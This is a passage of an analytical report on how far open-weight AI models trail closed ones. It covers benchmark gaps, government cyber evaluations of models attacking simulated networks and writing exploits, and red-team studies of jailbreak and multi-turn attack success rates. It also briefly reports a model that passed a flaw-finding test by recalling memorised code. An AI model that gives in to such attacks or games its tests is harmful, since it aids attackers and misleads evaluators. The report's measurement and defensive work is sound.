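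*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) found that open models were not catching up with closed ones in the period it covered. It used WeirdML, an independent benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks that require working code. DeepSeek's R1 was the first capable open reasoning model on these tasks, but it didn't match o1. R1's May update did better but still fell short. Several other Chinese models then roughly matched DeepSeek but did not surpass it, so after 11 months no open model had matched o1. Earlier, Llama 3.1 405B had taken more than a year to match GPT-4 on the same tasks.

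All three results could be correct. R1 could have matched o1-preview on popular math and science tests while remaining worse at unfamiliar programming problems. The four-month figure would then apply only to skills that resemble the tests in the Progress Index.

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and conclude that the time open-weight models take to match the first leading closed model halves with each era. In the early era, Llama 2 scored 39.9 on their scale against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open-weight models closed that gap only a year later, with Llama 3.1 405B. In the reasoning era, catching up took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

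Three eras are weak evidence that the lag is halving, and the fall from 8.5 months to between 4.8 and 6 is less than half. The result also depends on which model opens each era, which the researchers chose in hindsight. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, but they started the agentic era with Opus because users found it more reliable. The comparison is still useful to a developer considering a release lag because it measures how long an open-weight model takes to match a particular closed model.

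### Public and held-out tests

A model's benchmark score rises by more than its ability when its developer trains it on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, or lets the benchmark's questions get into the training data. Closed companies do this too, but Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively, which would make the measured gap between open and closed models smaller than the real one.

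*How far behind are open models?* (Ihle, 2026) compares how far open-weight models trail closed ones on eight held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public, and on nine public ones. For each benchmark, Ihle, who runs WeirdML, set a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart. He then measured the time between a closed model first reaching each score and an open-weight model doing so, which produced about 110 catch-up times. In May 2026, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the held-out benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

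Tuning may not explain the whole difference. All three benchmarks in Ihle's "reasoning" category are held-out, so open-weight models may be weaker at reasoning problems. People who run held-out tests also tend to use outside hosting companies for Chinese models, to keep the questions from the developers, and a faulty set-up at a host can lower the score without anyone noticing. OpenAI funded one of the held-out benchmarks, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems. For two others, ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, testers send the questions to closed models through the developers' own APIs. If this helped the closed models, they reached the scores earlier than they otherwise would have, and the gap looks longer than it is.

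Another weakness is that few benchmarks have results for every important model, so the first model on record to reach a score may not have been the first to do so. Ihle used Claude Opus 4.7, itself a closed model, to judge whether each of these models was really the first, and overruled it in some cases where it had been too strict.

These problems could shrink the difference between the two groups but probably don't remove it. WeirdML, SimpleBench and the time-horizon tests of the evaluation organisation METR each have one independent operator that runs all the models, and none has the exposure problem of FrontierMath or ARC-AGI. A newer test, with questions about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture, also fits the pattern. Few developers are likely to have trained for this task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on it in September 2026. Epoch found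 a gap of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October.

Ihle suspects that the gap is even larger in everyday work, because closed companies have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, but he calls this speculation. Cloutier and colleagues offer anecdotal support. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but their staff preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it.

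### Which index to believe

Kimi K3 trailed American models by three different amounts at its release, depending on the index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous commentator, measured the gap in two ways. It identified the closed American models that scored just above and below K3 and counted back from K3's release to their launches. It also fitted smooth trend lines to both countries' models and measured the distance between the lines.

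| Index | Gap from the nearest closed models | Gap between trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 3.1 months | not calculated |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (scaling01) | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is the figure people quote most often. scaling01 calculated that tests of agents and short programming tasks made up 58% of it in July 2026, and considers it more a measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability. The ECI gives more weight to mathematics, and in early results on FrontierMath, K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. K3's ECI score was preliminary when scaling01 calculated these gaps, with a 90% interval of about 154 to 158. Axios warned on launch day that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably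 K3 performed in real work.

Whether the gap appears to be closing can depend on the index. Dborin (2026), in the jokingly titled *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the Intelligence Index's trend and found that the gap would reach zero on that date. Dborin then repeated the analysis for 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis and found that the average gap had stayed just under five months for the whole period. In programming it had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while on most other tests it had grown moderately. On 3 December 2026, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on the Progress Index.

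Whether the gap appears to be narrowing depends as much on the starting date as on the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the June 2026 version of the Intelligence Index to older models. The widest gap was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the narrowest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. In Ihle's data, by contrast, the gap was smallest only weeks after V3, when R1 came out in January 2025, and has grown since. It is safer to say that Chinese developers have become much faster at matching closed models in programming than that the overall gap is narrowing.

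Lambert (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed picture in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. The best American companies pay large sums for training environments, simulated settings in which a model practises a task and receives automatic feedback. Developers slightly behind them, often in China, can buy the same environments later at a steep discount, which lets them keep up on any task that a popular index tests and that someone can turn into an environment. Lambert expects them to struggle more in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where much of the data is private and good benchmarks hardly exist. He considers Chinese models strong and rejects the idea that they do well only because their developers tune them to benchmarks.

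Even the most careful index reduces a model to one number, and Ho and colleagues admit that this can't be fully right. Claude models did better than the researchers' equation predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved images.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

All these estimates compare models that the public can use, but developers of closed models often have stronger ones in-house. Epoch AI lists this as a second reason why its four-month estimate may be too low. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in a limited programme on 7 April 2026, and its staff had been using a version since 24 February. Epoch had not given the model an ECI score, but scaling01 estimates about 161, slightly above the 159 of GPT-5.5 Pro, the best closed model in Epoch's study.

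Cloutier and colleagues consider whether longer safety testing at Anthropic and OpenAI has made Chinese companies look faster than they are. They reply that such delays are not new, since GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Mythos finished in mid-February, Anthropic's customers waited 114 days for Fable 5. Adding those 114 days to the 175-day gap would put Ergo more than nine months behind. This overstates the difference, because Amazon must also have taken some time to publish its model after finishing it.

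A release lag starts at the closed launch, so comparing public releases is the right way to judge its value. Longer private testing before that launch probably shortens the time until an equally capable open-weight release, because rivals keep working during the test. But it also keeps the capability from everyone while the test lasts.

### Looking back and looking forward

Epoch and Raschka both take today's best open-weight model and look back to when the frontier was at that level. A company that has just launched a closed model instead needs to know how long it will be before someone publishes an open-weight model that matches it.

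In Raschka's figures, the lag depends on which Fable model is the reference. The open-weight K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 and came out 64 days after it. K3.1 Pro also outscored Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched 148 days earlier, on 9 June. Unless another open-weight model reached Fable 5's level sooner, a release lag for Fable 5 could, in hindsight, have offered protection for up to five months, compared with only two for Fable 5.1. No open-weight model had matched Fable 5.2 by 3 December, so its catch-up time was still unknown.

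The backward-looking gap on release day is measured from the newest closed model that the open-weight model can match, so it captures only the shortest of the waits for an open-weight equal that have just ended. Ihle's method also counts the longer waits, which is one reason his figures are higher, but it leaves out closed models that no open-weight model has matched yet. Including them by their current age would not help much, because the newest would always appear to have led for only a few weeks.

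Epoch's score gap can be used to estimate roughly how long open-weight models would take to reach the early-2026 frontier, which was 8 points ahead of them. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so open-weight developers improving at the same speed would need about as long. In July, scaling01 instead extended the trends and estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview 11 months after its launch, or a little under nine months after if Moonshot or Z.ai kept up its own faster pace.

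K3.1 Pro has since provided a partial check on the forecast. It passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index seven months after the launch of Mythos Preview, and scaling01 puts Fable 5 only one ECI point below Mythos Preview. That is somewhat faster than the forecast, although Kimi K3 also did better on the Progress Index than on the ECI. A company choosing a release lag for a new model should probably expect rivals to take about five to nine months to match its general capability, but allow for a lead as short as Fable 5.1's two months.

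## What government tests show about dangerous capabilities

General benchmarks are a poor guide to the dangerous capabilities that developers want to delay. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested how well open-weight models can carry out cyberattacks, and in mid-2026 they found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. There seems to be no comparable measurement for biology, the other area that worries developers most.

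### CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. In April 2026, it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by then, on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). The two held-out benchmarks were PortBench, a test CAISI built of rewriting programs in another programming language, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

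To turn the results into one number per model, CAISI used item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing students who sit exams. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

CAISI assumes that a model's chance of succeeding at a task depends only on how far the model's ability exceeds the task's difficulty. It estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the observed successes and failures. Its one-parameter equation leaves out the steepness parameter α in Epoch AI's version, so it assumes every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well.

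On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving any task by ten, and a 200-point lead by about three. V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, these scores imply success rates of about 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

CAISI concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. In the results DeepSeek published, from tests it chose itself, V4 looked roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

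| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software, held-out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, held-out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
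| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests and came within five points on two more. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the other three, which include both held-out tests and the only cyber test.

CAISI says it committed to its test suite beforehand and did not select benchmarks by their results. That is a good answer to the objection that an American agency could have picked tests on which a Chinese model does badly, and DeepSeek, which reported on benchmarks it had selected, can't say the same. But it doesn't settle whether the suite is the right one. CAISI weights each domain equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain. If those weights apply to the nine tests that V4 took, the three on which it trailed badly make up half of the result. A suite with more science and less abstract reasoning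 would have produced a shorter lag, even if CAISI had fixed it just as early.

The cyber figure is also weaker evidence than the others. CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. CAISI ran V4 on only some of them and used the statistical model to estimate its score on the whole set. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench because it is held-out.

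CAISI guarded against misconfiguration, the most common technical failure, by running V4 on processors it rented itself, using the developer's recommended settings, and reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA score. Its eight-month estimate also agrees with the eight to ten months that *How far behind are open models?* found on held-out benchmarks at about the same time. The estimate is therefore credible for general ability on unfamiliar tasks. It is less useful as a measure of danger, because only one of the five domains concerns an obvious way to cause harm.

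### AISI's four to seven months in cyber

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber capabilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out.

The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or analysing an unfamiliar program. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them. Another 25 suited an apprentice, 19 suited a practitioner, and eight required an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

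At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4 matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. The one it describes in most detail, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier in cyber even when it was new. The headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates V4's lag, which was more than seven months on this test.

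In unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. The gap seems to have narrowed, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one comes from two models. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. The results also don't show whether a model that stalls halfway lacks the skill for the next step or is just bad at keeping track of a long job. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

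Open-weight models were much cheaper to use than the closed models they matched. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Comparable closed model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so actual costs may differ. At these prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts matter more than a few points on a benchmark if the model succeeds occasionally, but they won't help if it can't do one of the steps at all.

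### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 up close

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matches AISI's findings on the narrow tasks. CAISI found that the model's cyber capabilities were level with those of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and that its overall capabilities were level with those of GPT-5.2, which is six months older. In this case, open-weight developers were closer to the frontier in cyber than in overall capabilities.

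The overall figures for GLM-5.2 and V4, which suggest a two-month improvement, are not directly comparable. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 cover four domains and omit ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly. On the seven software, science and mathematics tests that both models took, GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4, sometimes above and sometimes below. Its better placing probably comes from its cyber scores and the change of suite. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

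For GLM-5.2, CAISI added ExploitBench, a test by Carnegie Mellon University researchers that measures a more dangerous cyber capability. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to attack a system. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 then raised the open-weight record. The two institutes tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before anyone could download the weights. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same test. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They also produced the most serious kind of exploit, which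 lets an attacker run any code on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 produced none of this kind.

On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 could autonomously attack small, poorly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

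K3 reached the end of this network once in ten attempts, so it isn't harmless there, even though it averaged only step 17. If attempts are independent and each has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, though one success in ten gives only a very rough estimate of that 10%. The range has no defenders or defensive software, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and always contains a path to the end. AISI's testers could start again after a failed attempt, but on a real network defenders might notice the first failure and the intruder might lose access.

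The institutes did not express K3's results in months. They ran only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall cyber score for K3 comes from ExploitBench alone. That benchmark covers a single piece of software, so it is a narrow basis for judging general cyber ability.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, later ran K3 on its own servers. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on them. The first closed model to solve one was GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so open-weight models were seven to eight months behind. Which model succeeds first depends partly on luck, and *How far behind are open models?* warns that closed models have an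 advantage if testers run more of them, since each extra model is another chance to be first. On Irregular's hardest suite, which requires finding new flaws in real software, K3 made progress but had no confirmed success.

Both institutes had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Customers get those models with filters in place, so a malicious outsider could not simply buy the 76% performance. Anyone with enough hardware could get K3's 32% from 27 July. The American lead over K3 was therefore smaller for attackers than the 44 points measured in the tests. If an American developer had published its weights that month, attackers would have gained all 44 points.

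### GLM-5.3 and Epoch's cyber index

K3 held the open-weight record for only a few weeks. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically for security work. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards.

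Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). That is more than double GLM-5.2's score and close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, although the two tests may have been set up differently. Developers' own scores deserve suspicion, especially after V4, but several outside evaluators have since confirmed that the model is strong. In September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

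Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, also tested GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considers the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, described the two models' results as close but not equal. Anthropic has an interest in portraying open-weight rivals as dangerous, but less reason to exaggerate how quickly one caught up with its own product.

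GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in exploit development. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, a little under five months later. In July, AISI cautioned that its estimated lag of four to seven months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 nearly did so, at least in exploit development.

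Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), found a longer lag for GLM-5.3. It was the best open-weight model on a version of Epoch's capabilities index for cyber tests, and it scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. The difference from Anthropic's finding may mean that GLM-5.3 is better at building exploits than at other cyber tasks. An index also averages over skills, while an attacker may need only the model's strongest one.

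Irregular's results support the view that GLM-5.3's capabilities are uneven. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) noted that it still trailed the leading models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes a separate test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, GLM-5.3 drew on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original.

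Closed models memorise too, so memorisation does not necessarily distort the lag. But it means scores on such tests overstate how well any model would find unknown flaws. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code is already in the weights.

Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 on real software. Mozilla publishes the code for security fixes to its Firefox browser some time before users receive them. Epoch reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This is clearer evidence than any benchmark score that an open-weight model can already do damage, but it doesn't measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, since closed models may have been able to do the same much earlier.

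### Why cyber and general lags differ

The sharpest contrast between cyber and general ability came in November 2025, when CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93% on one mathematics test, against GPT-5's 92%, but only 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, against GPT-5's 74%. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was weaker than K2 Thinking in science but beat it on Cybench with 50%, though it did worse than K2 Thinking on CAISI's other cyber test.

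This is partly because the mathematics tests had become too easy to separate strong models, whereas the best model could still outscore the others on difficult cyber tests.

Cyberattacks also require a model to keep working through long tasks. Irregular thinks K3's main weakness compared with closed models was unreliability on these tasks, more than a lack of security knowledge. The tasks required it to recover from setbacks and turn partial progress into a finished attack. A model can score highly on short questions without being good at this.

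The Decoder suggests that distillation may have played a role. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but little advanced help with cyberattacks. A model trained on them might come close to Claude in general but remain well behind in cyber capabilities. If so, a closed model's safeguards would slow rivals as well as attackers, and publishing its weights would remove that obstacle.

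This explanation is plausible but speculative. It depends on an accusation the test results cannot prove, and a developer that put less effort into security would show the same pattern. GLM-5.2 is a counterexample to any general rule, because CAISI found it closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. GLM-5.3 shows how much one developer can achieve in cyber by concentrating on it for a couple of months.

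Moonshot made the opposite choice with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyber-related data from both the text and the practice environments used in training, while trying to preserve general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the absolute frontier includes closed models, this aim would still allow Moonshot to publish weights as dangerous as the best closed model.

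No government appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro, so it is unclear how much ability the removal took away or how easily further training could restore it. Until someone measures this, the model's general lag, which Raschka put at 93 days on 3 December, should not be used as an estimate of its cyber lag. The best open-weight model for everyday work and the most dangerous one may now come from different companies.

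### The missing measurements in biology

No government institute appears to have published an estimate, in months, of how far open-weight models trail in biological capabilities that could help someone make a weapon. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and recorded how often it answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A model that gave detailed but wrong instructions would do badly on that test of safeguards, even though it might be of little use to an attacker.

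SaferAI, a research organisation, has come closest to measuring the lag. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The estimate is too vague for choosing a release lag, and it does not separate the two domains.

General science tests suggest a small gap. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA-Diamond, which includes graduate-level biology questions, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5 and 93% for Mythos Preview. On FrontierScience, it scored 75% and Mythos Preview scored 83%. But answering exam questions is different from guiding a novice through laboratory work, which would require a model to diagnose problems from incomplete descriptions. The gap in practical help could be much larger than the gap in knowledge, or close to zero.

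In August 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models and found them nearly as good on most of its biological tests, which also suggests a short lag. However, the comparison is more than a year old and did not measure gpt-oss against closed frontier models. A developer that fears biological misuse would have to test the best open-weight models itself before deciding how much a delay could achieve.

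### What a six-month lag would have protected

For a model at the closed frontier and a release lag of six months, the measurements give the following results.

| Evidence | Months to catch up | Months of protection | Months withheld after a rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 on cyber tests (CAISI) and narrow tasks (AISI) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview in exploit development (Fasano and colleagues) | just under 5 | just under 5 | just over 1 |
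| GLM-5.2 on simulated networks (AISI) | just under 7 | 6 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 on Epoch's cyber index (Barry) | 6–7 | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro overall (CAISI) | 8 | 6 | 0 |

In cyber, a six-month lag would thus have given about four to six months of protection. The first four months look well worth having if the developer takes cyberattacks seriously. The last two would still have delayed attacks on whole networks, but by then rivals had matched the narrower skills that a person could combine into an attack. These figures describe the past, so a company that has just made a large jump may get more time.

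Delaying open release gives less protection when the company is behind the closed frontier, because open-weight developers have been catching up since the leader's launch. If they need six months to match the leader and the company gets there in two, its delay can protect for four months at most. A delay by Amazon or Thinking Machines would therefore give less protection than one by Anthropic or OpenAI, even if open-weight developers took the same time to catch up with the leader.

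A delay meant to limit cyberattacks also withholds the model from people whose work has nothing to do with hacking. Moonshot's approach would avoid this trade-off if it worked, because a company could release a version with weak cyber skills early and keep the full version closed. Someone would first have to show that the missing skills are hard to restore.

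## Whether Western open-weight models are safer than Chinese ones

If people are going to download a near-frontier model anyway, a Western developer could argue for publishing early to give them a safe one. This argument works only if Western open-weight models are safer than Chinese ones. "Safer" can mean that a model refuses harmful requests as shipped, that it resists hijacking by hostile text, that it stays safe after someone deliberately modifies it, or that it is free of censorship, hidden behaviour and insecure output. Some Western open-weight models refuse more reliably than some Chinese ones, and they probably repeat less Chinese state propaganda. Nobody seems to have shown that Western models stay safe after modification. The Western advantage also looks larger than it is in the best-known figures, because they mostly compare Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones.

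### Refusing harmful requests

The most widely quoted comparison is CAISI's September 2025 test of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from CAISI's parent institute, NIST, reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives similar figures for detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted subjects: 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models.

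Of the four American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight; GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 are closed. NIST gives one figure for the American models without saying which of them it covers. If gpt-oss was included and each model counted equally, it answered at most 32% of the requests, and that many only if the other three refused everything. Even 32% would be far better than DeepSeek's 94%, but gpt-oss could still be much worse than the closed models.

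Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better when CAISI tested it in July 2026. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and tried 30 public jailbreaks to find the one that worked best on each model. Even with the most effective jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. It was more permissive when the malicious purpose was less obvious. In ten exploit-building tasks, it never refused in up to 300 messages. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

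All the American models in these tests of GLM-5.2 were closed, and CAISI left their developers' filters on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters, as a company that had downloaded them might. This fairly compares what each kind of customer gets, but it doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would behave if OpenAI published its weights, because the filters would stay on OpenAI's servers.

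In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), security researchers at Cisco, avoided this problem by testing only open-weight models, five Western and three Chinese. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts. They then had another AI model hold longer conversations, usually of five to ten turns, in which it pursued 96 malicious aims and adapted to the answers. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

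| Open-weight model | Developer | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Google (US) | 15% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI (US) | 6% | 40% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai (China) | 7% | 48% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft (US) | 6% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | 18% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba (China) | 13% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta (US) | 17% | 87% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral (France) | 22% | 93% |

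In the conversations, attacks succeeded 60% of the time on average against the Western models and 71% against the Chinese ones. Much of this difference comes from Gemma, a one-billion-parameter model that may have been too weak to produce what the attacker wanted. Without Gemma, the Western average is 68%. The success rate depends far more on the developer than on the country. Chang and colleagues suggest that Meta and Alibaba concentrated on their models' capability and left safety largely to whoever deploys them, whereas Google and OpenAI built more safety into their models.

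These results are more useful for comparing developers' habits than for judging current models. Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 date from 2024 and the Chinese models from 2025, so the Western models were at a disadvantage. The researchers used an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, both to attack the models and to judge whether the attacks had worked. Cisco also sells protection against such attacks.

*AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (July 2026) is a more recent comparison that includes a large open-weight model from the American chipmaker Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The cloud company Ubicloud commissioned the study from Superagent.sh and published it. The testers first scored the models on published safety benchmarks, then used an AI attacker that looked for weaknesses in each model and changed tactics when an attempt failed. They also read the models' visible reasoning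 and counted a refusal as a failure if the reasoning revealed the forbidden content. The benchmark and attack scores each average five areas, including refusals, hijacking and the protection of secrets, and 100 is the safest.

| Model | Type | Published benchmarks | Adaptive attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed, American | 95 | 90 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight, Chinese | 94 | 58 | 27 of 64 |
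| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open-weight, American | 94 | 50 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight, Chinese | 79 | 35 | 40 of 63 |

Kimi and Nemotron were so close that the difference could easily be chance, while Claude, the closed model, was far ahead of both. Ubicloud attributes Claude's lead to the safety systems that people also get when they call it through Anthropic's servers, but the study did not test this explanation. If it is right, publishing Claude's weights would not give deployers a model as safe as the one in the first row.

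DeepSeek did badly in all these comparisons, and it also did badly in a test by the research organisation FAR.AI, which included no Western model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but three kinds of attack that required little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time. One of them was a public jailbreak for the previous model, which worked unchanged. For refusals, gpt-oss is probably a better choice than a DeepSeek model. The case for choosing a Western open-weight model over GLM or Kimi is much weaker.

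### Resisting hijacking

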